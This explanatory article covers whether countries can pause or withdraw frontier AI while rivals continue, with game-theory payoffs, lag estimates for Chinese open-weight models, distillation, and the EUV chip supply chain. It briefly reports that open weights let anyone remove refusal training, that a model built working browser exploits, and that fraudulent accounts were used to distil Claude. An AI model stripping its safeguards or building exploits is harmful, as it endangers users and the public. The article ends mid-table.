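# Can countries reverse course on advanced AI once rivals have it?

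## What it would mean for a country to reverse course on AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work such as writing, programming, planning and interpreting images. The most capable systems at any given time are called frontier models, and companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. A country reverses course on AI when it slows or halts the development of stronger models, or withdraws the systems it already has from use. Other countries may do none of these things, so the question is what a country loses by giving up the technology while a rival keeps it.

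Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, offers a historical answer in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), recalling what people outside Europe learned in the 19th century about having no industry when their opponents had it. He does not conclude that everyone should race, and he attacks the plan of building dangerous AI first to gain time to make it safe. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes the same dilemma in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): not building AI may simply leave it to authoritarian powers, but building it too fast is reckless. In December 2026 Amodei opposed a pause by the United States alone, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He rated the chance of China joining a global pause as "very low" but thought such a pause was still worth trying for.

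### Training, weights and chips

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers find the weights through training, in which a computer runs the model on huge amounts of text and other data, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change the weights.

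Both activities use compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Suppose a hypothetical model has 100 billion weights and trains on 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, so the total is 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years, and 10,000 such chips would need about 17 days. Running the model takes far less compute. It needs roughly two operations per weight per token, so one chip would take about half a second to produce a thousand-token answer.

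A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a 200-gigabyte file that fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and a modest number of chips can run it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and nobody can recall the copies afterward. Each AI chip, by contrast, has to be manufactured, and very few firms can do that. Customs officers can stop chips at a border, and inspectors can count them. Chips also keep working for years after they are sold, so a supplier who stops selling to a country limits the growth of its stock but leaves the existing stock in place.

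### What slowing, halting and withdrawing require

To slow development, a government needs a limit on the rate of progress and a way to measure it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests limiting how companies use their compute. They would have to spend at least, say, 70% of it on running models for outside customers and another 25% or so on safety research open to scrutiny, leaving about 5% for everything else, including training stronger models. To enforce this, someone would have to continuously monitor what the chips in each data centre are doing.

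A halt is easier to define. In the same proposal, it means raising the share for outside customers to 100%, so that any training run breaks the rule. The AI Futures Project treats this as a stopgap, and the difficulty comes later, when someone has to decide what may resume. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates "red-lighting" (stopping all further progress) from "green-lighting" (approving the next step once it is safe enough). An international body that green-lights new models would struggle to judge them unless member countries shared algorithms they would rather keep secret.

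A government can carry out a withdrawal without a treaty or foreign inspectors by ordering its own agencies to stop using a system, but it needs a substitute for the work the system did. *The Great AI Game* (2026), by Johannes Späth of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, reports that in tests, a US military targeting cell of 20 people with AI software matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person cell used in the 2003 Iraq war. On those figures, a force that gave up the software would have to find about 1,980 people or accept slower targeting. The loss from withdrawal is immediate, while the loss from a halt grows for as long as the rival keeps going.

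How much a country loses by reversing course also depends on the country. Späth argues that only the United States and China are really competing for the frontier, and that other states can get all the AI they strategically need without building frontier models. If so, a middle-sized country would lose little by renouncing frontier training, but withdrawal would hurt it nearly as much as it would hurt a great power.

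### Diffusion and concentration

People who think restraint is pointless usually point to diffusion, the spread of a capability beyond whoever had it first. They argue that if a country halts, its rivals will reach its level a little later and then pass it. Späth calls this a rubber-band dynamic, because open models have repeatedly closed the gap to the frontier within months. In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, drew the political conclusion that there could be no moratorium without losing the competitive edge to China. Qi Xijia reported his remarks in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

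Secrecy strengthens the argument. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, points out that developers can copy weights and train models covertly, and that nobody may recognise a dangerous capability until it exists. The paper also describes a bias that may lead leaders to speed up the race if falling behind looks certain and immediate while an AI catastrophe looks merely possible and distant.

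The opposing argument relies on the concentrated supply of chips. Carlsmith observes that frontier research, training and use all depend on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives anyone seeking restraint real leverage. Ten thousand chips are hard to hide, and a handful of companies, above all the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, make the ones that matter, as Sara Ann Brackett notes in *Supply chain* (2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank. Governments with authority over those companies can track the chips or withhold them.

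Algorithmic progress is the weak point of limits on compute. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, and Carlsmith notes that such research is much harder to monitor than chips are. If the compute needed for some level of performance halves every year, a limit set at one eighth of today's requirement holds for only three years. Brackett judges that American controls on AI chip exports to China have slowed the country's AI ambitions without crippling them, which fits this pattern.

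But the diffusion argument may prove less than its supporters claim. If a laggard can catch up within months, so can a country that halted and then changed its mind, provided it kept its chips and engineers. Fast diffusion makes a lead less valuable, so a country loses less by pausing.

The diffusion argument is strongest for models that already exist, because nobody can recall a published file. The concentration argument matters most for the next, larger model, which somebody still has to train on a great many chips. A few countries could quite possibly halt further development and still have no way to make anyone withdraw the models they already run.

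### A game with two countries

A simple model from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, helps show what would have to change. Countries A and B each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to restrain (halt development of stronger AI models) or to build. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists A's first.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
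| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B restrains. Then A can expect:

- from restraining: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- from building: 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*

Restraint is better for A only if 4*p* > 2 + 3*p*, which requires *p* > 2. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, A builds whatever it believes about B. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents a matrix with this structure as the logic behind racing, then rejects that logic, arguing that racing brings its own dangers, that its benefits may be overrated, and that it makes opponents more likely to race.

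Suppose that chip suppliers can refuse to sell to a country that builds alone, and that this cuts its payoff from 5 to 3. Building is then worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is better if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, if the country is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will show restraint too (*p* > 2/3). For any payoff *T* below 6 from building alone, the threshold is 2/(6 − *T*). At *T* = 4 the threshold is 1, so even a country certain of its rival's restraint does equally well either way. The threshold falls to one half at *T* = 2.

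Leverage, the power to give or withhold something another country needs, can lower *T*, the payoff from building while a rival holds back. Verification, which means checking by inspection, technical means or intelligence that a party keeps its word, can raise *p*, a country's confidence that its rival has stopped. Neither is enough alone. If *T* is 5, a country that is certain its rival has stopped still does better by building, with a payoff of 5 rather than 4. If *T* is 3 but the country is only 50% confident, building is still better, with an expected payoff of 2.5 rather than 2.

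One of the players may control the suppliers. Suppose A does, and its leverage cuts only B's payoff to 3, while A keeps its 5. A still builds whatever B does. Knowing this, B builds too, since 2 is better than 0. One-sided leverage can weaken a rival, but in this game it produces restraint only if its holder also accepts limits. The Chinese experts whom Qi quotes made roughly this complaint. They saw American calls to slow down and American refusals to stop as two ways of containing China.

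Even with both payoffs at 3, mutual building remains stable, because a country that expects its rival to build does better by building too. The game now has two stable outcomes, and which one the countries reach depends on whether they trust each other. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, already has this structure because the race is so dangerous.

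The original payoffs can be adjusted to include danger. Suppose each country that builds creates a risk of losing control of AI that takes *d* points from both countries. Building alone is then worth 5 − *d*, restraining alone −*d*, and building together 2 − 2*d* each. Restraint is better when *p* > 2 − *d*. If *d* is 1 or less, building is always at least as good as restraint. If *d* is 1.5, a country needs to be more than half sure that its rival will restrain. If *d* is above 2, it should restrain whatever the rival does.

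*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops a fuller version with a frontrunner and a laggard, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. It also finds that a pause becomes rational for both states once they see losing control as bad enough, and that a smaller prize for winning lowers that threshold. Unlike the symmetric table, the model can show the frontrunner pausing out of fear while the laggard races to overtake it. In the model, the pull towards racing is strongest when the two are nearly level. Diffusion therefore makes a pause easier to reach by shrinking the prize, but harder by bringing the rivals closer together.

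A real government could stop frontier AI training and resume if no rival followed. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a company do this. Over ten rounds of the first game, a country that restrains itself alone in round one loses 2 points. If the rival then follows for good, the country gains 2 extra points in each of the nine remaining rounds, so the trial is worthwhile if the chance of being followed is above one in nine. This assumes that the country can recover the lost ground, which anyone who believes a short lead in AI could be decisive will dispute.

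### Weaponized interdependence

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the standard theory of how a country gains the power to change another country's payoffs. They argue that trade and communication networks tend to centralise, whereas many scholars of globalisation had expected them to spread power around. New participants connect to whoever already has the most connections, costs fall as a hub grows, and eventually most of the traffic passes through a few firms or institutions. Businesses create these hubs for efficiency, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against other states.

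The state can gather information from whatever passes through the hub, which the theory calls the panopticon effect, or cut others off from the hub, which it calls the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative whose messages banks use to arrange international payments, has been used in both ways. According to a Lawfare review of a later book on the theory, the United States used SWIFT data after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to target organisations that funded terrorist groups, and in 2012 the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT into cutting off Iranian banks. In terms of the game, a panopticon raises or lowers *p* by showing what the rival is doing, and a chokepoint lowers *T*.

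A country needs institutions that can use a hub, as well as the hub itself. The European Union hosted SWIFT but lacked a sanctions office like the US Treasury's, and Farrell and Newman find that it could exert control only when its member states agreed unanimously. Some markets also have no hub. Oil, for example, has too many sellers for any one of them to shut a buyer out. Edward Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that this kind of control requires a near monopoly, and he counts AI chips as an example, with Nvidia alone holding more than 85% of the market.

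Chokepoints also become less effective with use. When the United States cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from its suppliers, Farrell and Newman report, the Chinese government appears to have rethought its reliance on foreign chipmakers and its need for its own factories. They consider allies defecting a greater threat to American leverage, because allies control other important hubs or could credibly build substitutes. Restraint on AI might have to last for years, and each year without supplies gives the target more reason to find another supplier.

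In *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman argue that the United States now faces powers with chokepoints of their own. The leading example is China's hold on rare earths, a group of metals that industry needs. In principle, this could make the game less one-sided, since each country could now reduce what the other gains by building alone. But each could just as well use its chokepoint to make the other lift its restrictions.

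## How fast Chinese models caught up, from DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In September 2024 the American company OpenAI previewed o1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, and let anyone download the weights. R1 rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to an estimate in *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

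Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, a newsletter article of July 2026, puts R1 down to speed: DeepSeek switched to reasoning models sooner than many American companies did. The same article regards Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a different kind of achievement, because Moonshot had no sudden change of direction to exploit. It made a much larger model and improved the data, algorithms and tools that every developer works on. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its 2.8 trillion weights ten days later, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Moonshot also published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

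Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with far more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and software rewards it for success. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, by 5 November. Moonshot made this improvement in three months without building a new base model, so a halt that covered only new base models would not have stopped it.

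### Measuring the lag

The benchmarks a developer chooses to report are a poor guide to how far behind it is. Outside researchers have tried to measure the capability lag, the time between one developer reaching a level of performance and another matching it. Their estimates range from two to ten months, mostly because they use different tests, count from different dates and disagree about when one model has matched another.

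Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the world's best model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

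The estimated lag depends on how Epoch AI defines catching up. It counts an open model as level with an older leader if the leader is "not clearly better". To test this, Epoch AI redraws its set of benchmark scores at random many times and recalculates the index each time. The open model has caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these redraws. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). But the margins of error overlap widely, so K2.6 could still count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or something newer. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the average lag for 2026 rises from four months to six.

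In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) instead measures the lag from individual releases, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The model scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. R1 was 130 days behind when it was released, and K3 was 95 days behind. No stronger open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. By then, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

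Any lag measured on release day is therefore a low point. Suppose a developer releases a model every 90 days and each is 64 days behind when it comes out. The lag climbs from 64 days to 154 before the next release, and averages 109. The lag also varies a good deal from one release to the next. Using an older Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026.

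Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and the closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months. The open models therefore lagged by about 4.4 months, the time it took the closed models' task length to grow by a factor of 1.74 (5.5 × log₂(1.74)).

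The published figures for cybersecurity look worse for open models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months before it. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives this second result less weight because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long task. Through most of 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

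Three months later, in October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag for a newer model, GLM-5.3. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts GLM-5.3 at 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). But Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, according to the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). Counted from August rather than October, the lag is four or five months, well inside AISI's range, so the longer figure need not mean that open models had fallen further behind.

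Estimates of the gap differ most because they rely on different tests. Across 17 benchmarks, open models trail closed ones by 4 to 6 months where the questions are public and by 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do more of this. The private figures may be somewhat too high, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers a model's score. R1 shows how much the choice of test matters. It trailed o1-preview by 130 days on Raschka's index, yet on the tasks in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* open models had still not caught up with o1 after 11 months.

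| What was compared | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI's general index | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Artificial Analysis index, by Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 3 |
| Length of tasks, by Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Cybersecurity, by AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Cybersecurity, by Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
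| 17 benchmarks, public questions | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| 17 benchmarks, private questions | 2026 | 8 to 10 |

All these figures compare models that the public can use, and leading American companies do not always release their best models. Let *h* be the time a leader keeps a finished model to itself, and *f* the same delay for the follower. The true lag is the measured lag plus *h* − *f*. If an American company holds a model for three months and a Chinese company releases its model after two weeks, a measured lag of four months means a true lag of about six and a half. Nobody outside the companies knows *h*, and it probably grows when a company thinks a model is dangerous.

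The figures also cover only open-weight models, and China has closed ones too. So far this makes little difference. In April 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly below the open Kimi K2.6 on Epoch AI's index, and in July Interconnects ranked both K3 and GLM-5.2 above Alibaba's best closed model. If Chinese companies started keeping their strongest models private, the open-weight lag would no longer fairly measure the country's position.

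### How capabilities cross borders

Downloading a model's weights is the fastest way to catch up. At two bytes each, K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes, which would fit on about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressed copies need fewer chips. K3 is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many parts of which only a few work on any one token, so each token involves only 104 billion weights. A university or a mid-sized company could run K3 and train it further for its own purposes.

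According to Interconnects, Chinese companies published their weights mainly to win users and attention, especially in California. The government has since made openness a national position. In July 2026, the week Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping committed the country to open-source AI in a speech at the World AI Conference.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses most of its control over misuse. AISI points out that the developer can no longer watch for abuse or ban users, and that anyone with the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Moonshot tried to address this before releasing K3.1 Pro by removing material on hacking from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's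 33%. As an example of what such a model can do, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each.

A closed model's abilities can also spread through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, discards the wrong answers and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. Answers that include the reasoning are the most valuable, because they serve as worked examples that the developer would otherwise have to buy from experts or find by costly trial and error. The developer does not need the stronger model's weights. DeepSeek openly distilled its own work, training six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them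 written with R1. Some of the six were versions of Llama, from the American company Meta, so AI technology was moving between the two countries in both directions.

American developers have tried to block distillation by rivals. Their terms of service forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs, and from o1 onward OpenAI showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, partly for competitive reasons. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said it was building software to detect distillation in its traffic, checking accounts more strictly, sharing what it learned with other companies and working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for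 training. These measures make copying harder but cannot prevent it altogether, because developers still have to give customers the answers they pay for, and a patient buyer can spread its questions over many accounts until they look like ordinary use.

Distillation's contribution is harder to estimate. If those 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they totaled 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3, the model R1 was built on. But 800,000 examples were enough to turn ordinary small models into passable reasoning models, so a small amount of post-training data can have a large effect. Interconnects argues that K3 is too good for copying to have been more than a minor cause. That seems right about K3 as a whole, though distillation could still have had a large effect on particular skills.

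Methods also spread through published research, and K3's design shows how long that takes. A standard language model compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Gated DeltaNet, a method published in late 2024, instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it as the model processes the text. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Moonshot developed a variant, described it in a paper, and used it in 69 of K3's 93 layers. Interconnects reports that by mid-2026 Alibaba, the American chipmaker Nvidia and the American research institute Ai2 had all adopted related designs. Moonshot says its design changes, together with better data and training, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2, its July 2025 model.

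Researchers who move between countries carry knowledge that nobody writes down, such as which promising experiments failed. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and did research at Google and Facebook. But Chinese labs may depend less on experience gained abroad than they once did. Zegart and Johnston, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China, so an American ban on hiring or visas would not have affected them.

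### What falling costs do for followers and leaders

A follower also benefits from waiting, because the same result takes less computing each year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of performance about sixfold a year. If a result needs *C* operations today, it needs *C*/6ᵗ after *t* years. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and with the chip from the earlier example, which sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

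| | Operations needed | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | about 29,000 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | about 4,800 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 800 |

Few companies could assemble the first of these clusters and a great many could assemble the last.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This figure often appears beside the sixfold one, but it measures the cost of using a model, which falls with cheaper chips and smaller models as well as with better algorithms. It helps show who can afford to run AI of a certain quality. Dividing 10²⁶ training operations by 13 would be a mistake, because the figure doesn't measure training compute. Multiplying the two rates would also be a mistake, because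 some of the same improvements contribute to both.

Chinese companies have caught up faster than the usual rate of algorithmic progress can explain. In January 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150.0 of GPT-5, then less than six months old. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, they should have improved by a factor of about 2.3 between the two releases, which leaves a factor of nearly five to explain. Some of it may be error, since Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and some may come from tuning to public tests. The rest would have to come from Moonshot being unusually efficient or from the advantages of going second. A follower knows which methods work and can skip the experiments that failed,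 and Interconnects attributes much of the Chinese companies' ability to train with less computing to this.

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that greater efficiency has two effects and is not purely an equaliser. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including the one with the most compute, can reach a higher level than before. The companies with the largest clusters will therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and will have some time to prepare before others reach them.

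Of the AI compute delivered worldwide since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Suppose that a leader can do a training run of 10²⁶ operations and a follower can do one of 1.4 × 10²⁵, a seventh as much. If algorithms become six times more efficient over the next year, the follower's run will be worth 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations at the old efficiency, almost what the leader had at the start. But the leader's run will then be worth 6 × 10²⁶, still seven times the follower's. Closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, according to another Interconnects article, and open models are permanently trying to catch up.

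On this simple model, a country with a seventh of the compute would trail by about 13 months. Nearly every estimate in the first table is well below that. The comparison is rough because Chinese companies have had fewer customers to serve, so they could spend a larger share of their compute on training, and because they rent Nvidia chips in other countries, which a count of chips by location misses. Still, such a short lag is what one would expect if followers were getting some of their progress from the leader.

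### What would happen if the leader stopped

Given a four-month lag, the diffusion argument implies that China would catch up four months into an American halt and then pull ahead. The prediction that China would catch up is sound, because until then it could keep copying what the United States had already done, using published papers and commercially available models that would remain accessible during a halt.

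Once the follower catches up, it has nothing left to copy and has to find the next advance itself. Let *L* be the lag in months and *c* the share of the follower's progress that depended on having a leader ahead of it. If the leader halts for *t* months, where *t* is greater than *L*, the follower ends up ahead by (1 − *c*)(*t* − *L*), measured in months of progress at the old pace. Nobody has measured *c*, so the examples below use invented values for it and a halt of one year.

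| Share of progress that depended on the leader | Follower's lead if the lag was 4 months | If it was 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 5 months |
| Half | 4 months | 2.5 months |
| Three-quarters | 2 months | 1.25 months |

In the top row, the diffusion argument is strong, at least against a long halt by one country alone. In the bottom row, a year's halt would leave the leader a couple of months behind. It could then catch up much as Chinese companies have, particularly if they kept publishing their weights. Slowing down would erode a lead more gradually than halting, so a leader four months ahead that slowed to half speed would keep some of its advantage for eight months.

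The evidence on *c* is mixed. DeepSeek's quick move to reasoning models and Moonshot's advances in design show that both companies can do original research, so a value near one is hard to believe. K3.1 Pro also scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench, which is a further sign of independence if the score reflects general ability rather than preparation for that test. But the unexplained factor of five in compute supports a higher value, as does the fact that every model whose lag Raschka reports came out behind the frontier. Nobody has yet seen how fast a Chinese company moves with no one ahead of it. I can't estimate *c* with any confidence, but zero, the value the usual argument relies on, seems the least likely.

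The lag also comes from a period when both countries were building as fast as they could, so it cannot be used to predict what would happen under a joint halt, when no one would be advancing the frontier for others to follow.

Nobody can recall K3.1 Pro's weights, so a country that stopped using AI of that quality would have to assume that its rivals and many private groups still had it. The country could also reverse its decision later by downloading the weights again.

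## Why the machines that make AI chips come from so few places

The chips that run Kimi K3.1 Pro are far harder to copy than its weights, because several steps in making them depend on at most three companies. The step with the fewest suppliers is printing circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, a company in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, makes every machine on the market that does this. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that one machine has about 100,000 parts and takes 40 freight containers, three cargo planes and 20 trucks to ship.

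### Printing a circuit with EUV light

A factory makes dozens of AI chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds them up layer by layer. For each layer, it deposits a film of material and coats it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. It then projects a pattern of light onto the photoresist, develops it, and etches away the material left uncovered. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 says that a wafer can take up to six months to go through hundreds of such steps. The projection step, called lithography, limits how small the circuit's features can be.

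A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure:

CD = *k*₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and *k*₁ depends on the process. With *k*₁ at 0.3, a demanding but realistic value, the main types of machine compare as follows:

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Smallest feature |
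|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

The older DUV machines use lasers and glass lenses, and the immersion type improves the NA by keeping a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. EUV light is much harder to work with. According to ASML, a generator fires droplets of molten tin through a chamber at 70 metres a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that electrons break away from its atoms. The plasma gives off EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second, so the droplets are only 1.4 millimetres apart.

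Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors and keeps most of the light's path close to a vacuum. One set of mirrors directs the light onto the mask, a reflective plate with the pattern for one layer of the chip. Another set shrinks the reflected image to a quarter of its size and focuses it on the wafer, which then moves along for the next exposure. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, each component has to be positioned to within a nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre.

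The light reflects off about eleven mirrors before it reaches the wafer, and each mirror returns at most 70% of it (Winston, 2026, *ASML*). At most about 2% of the light (0.7¹¹) therefore reaches the wafer. If a rival's mirrors returned 65%, less than 1% would reach the wafer, and the rival's machine would need more than twice as long for each exposure.

### How ASML became the only supplier

The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first images with EUV lithography in the mid-1980s. American government laboratories soon took up the idea, funded by the Department of Energy and later by chipmakers. Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*, a history published by ASML, says the company started its own programme in 1997 and joined with the American one in 1999. Japan ran separate programmes. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, the year one of its leading engineers had once expected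 volume production. The first commercial product with EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019.

Much of the delay came from the light source. ASML needed 250 watts of EUV light to process 125 wafers an hour, roughly the speed that would make the machine economical for its customers, and for years the source fell far short. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, agreed to help pay for the research and bought stakes in ASML. The next year ASML bought Cymer, the San Diego company developing the source.

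Few companies could have kept spending on EUV research for as long as ASML did, and the market has little room for a second supplier. ASML can build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, according to ASML (2026), and a handful of chipmakers buy them all. Two customers provided 38% of its sales in 2025. A newcomer would have to repeat most of the research and then compete for a few dozen orders a year against a company that spends €4.7 billion annually on research and development. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon still compete with ASML in DUV machines, but neither sells EUV ones.

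A newcomer would also have to find suppliers. ASML buys about 80% of its materials and parts, by cost, from other companies. The German company Zeiss makes all of ASML's optics under an exclusive arrangement. If Zeiss stopped supplying ASML for long, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business, according to ASML's report. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser that strikes the tin droplets. The droplet generator and some of the stages and sensors come from the United States.

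### An AI chip's route through the supply chain

An AI chip such as Nvidia's starts as a design for tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Engineers rely on electronic design automation software to arrange the transistors, check the wiring and simulate the result. Nvidia has no chip factories of its own, so it sends its designs to TSMC, a foundry, which is a company that makes chips designed by other companies.

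TSMC's machines need wafers and chemicals that few companies can make pure enough. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* reports that the United States, Germany and Japan have critical capacity in hyperpure polysilicon, the raw material for wafers, and that Japan has a near monopoly in specialty chemicals. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it after exposure.

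The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits next to it and supplies data much faster than ordinary memory can. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and the American company Micron makes the rest. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring. A processor is of little use until it is packaged, and Brackett points out that packaging has become a bottleneck in American efforts to make AI chips at home.

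The shares in this table are approximate and date from 2024 or 2025:

| Step | Serious suppliers | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
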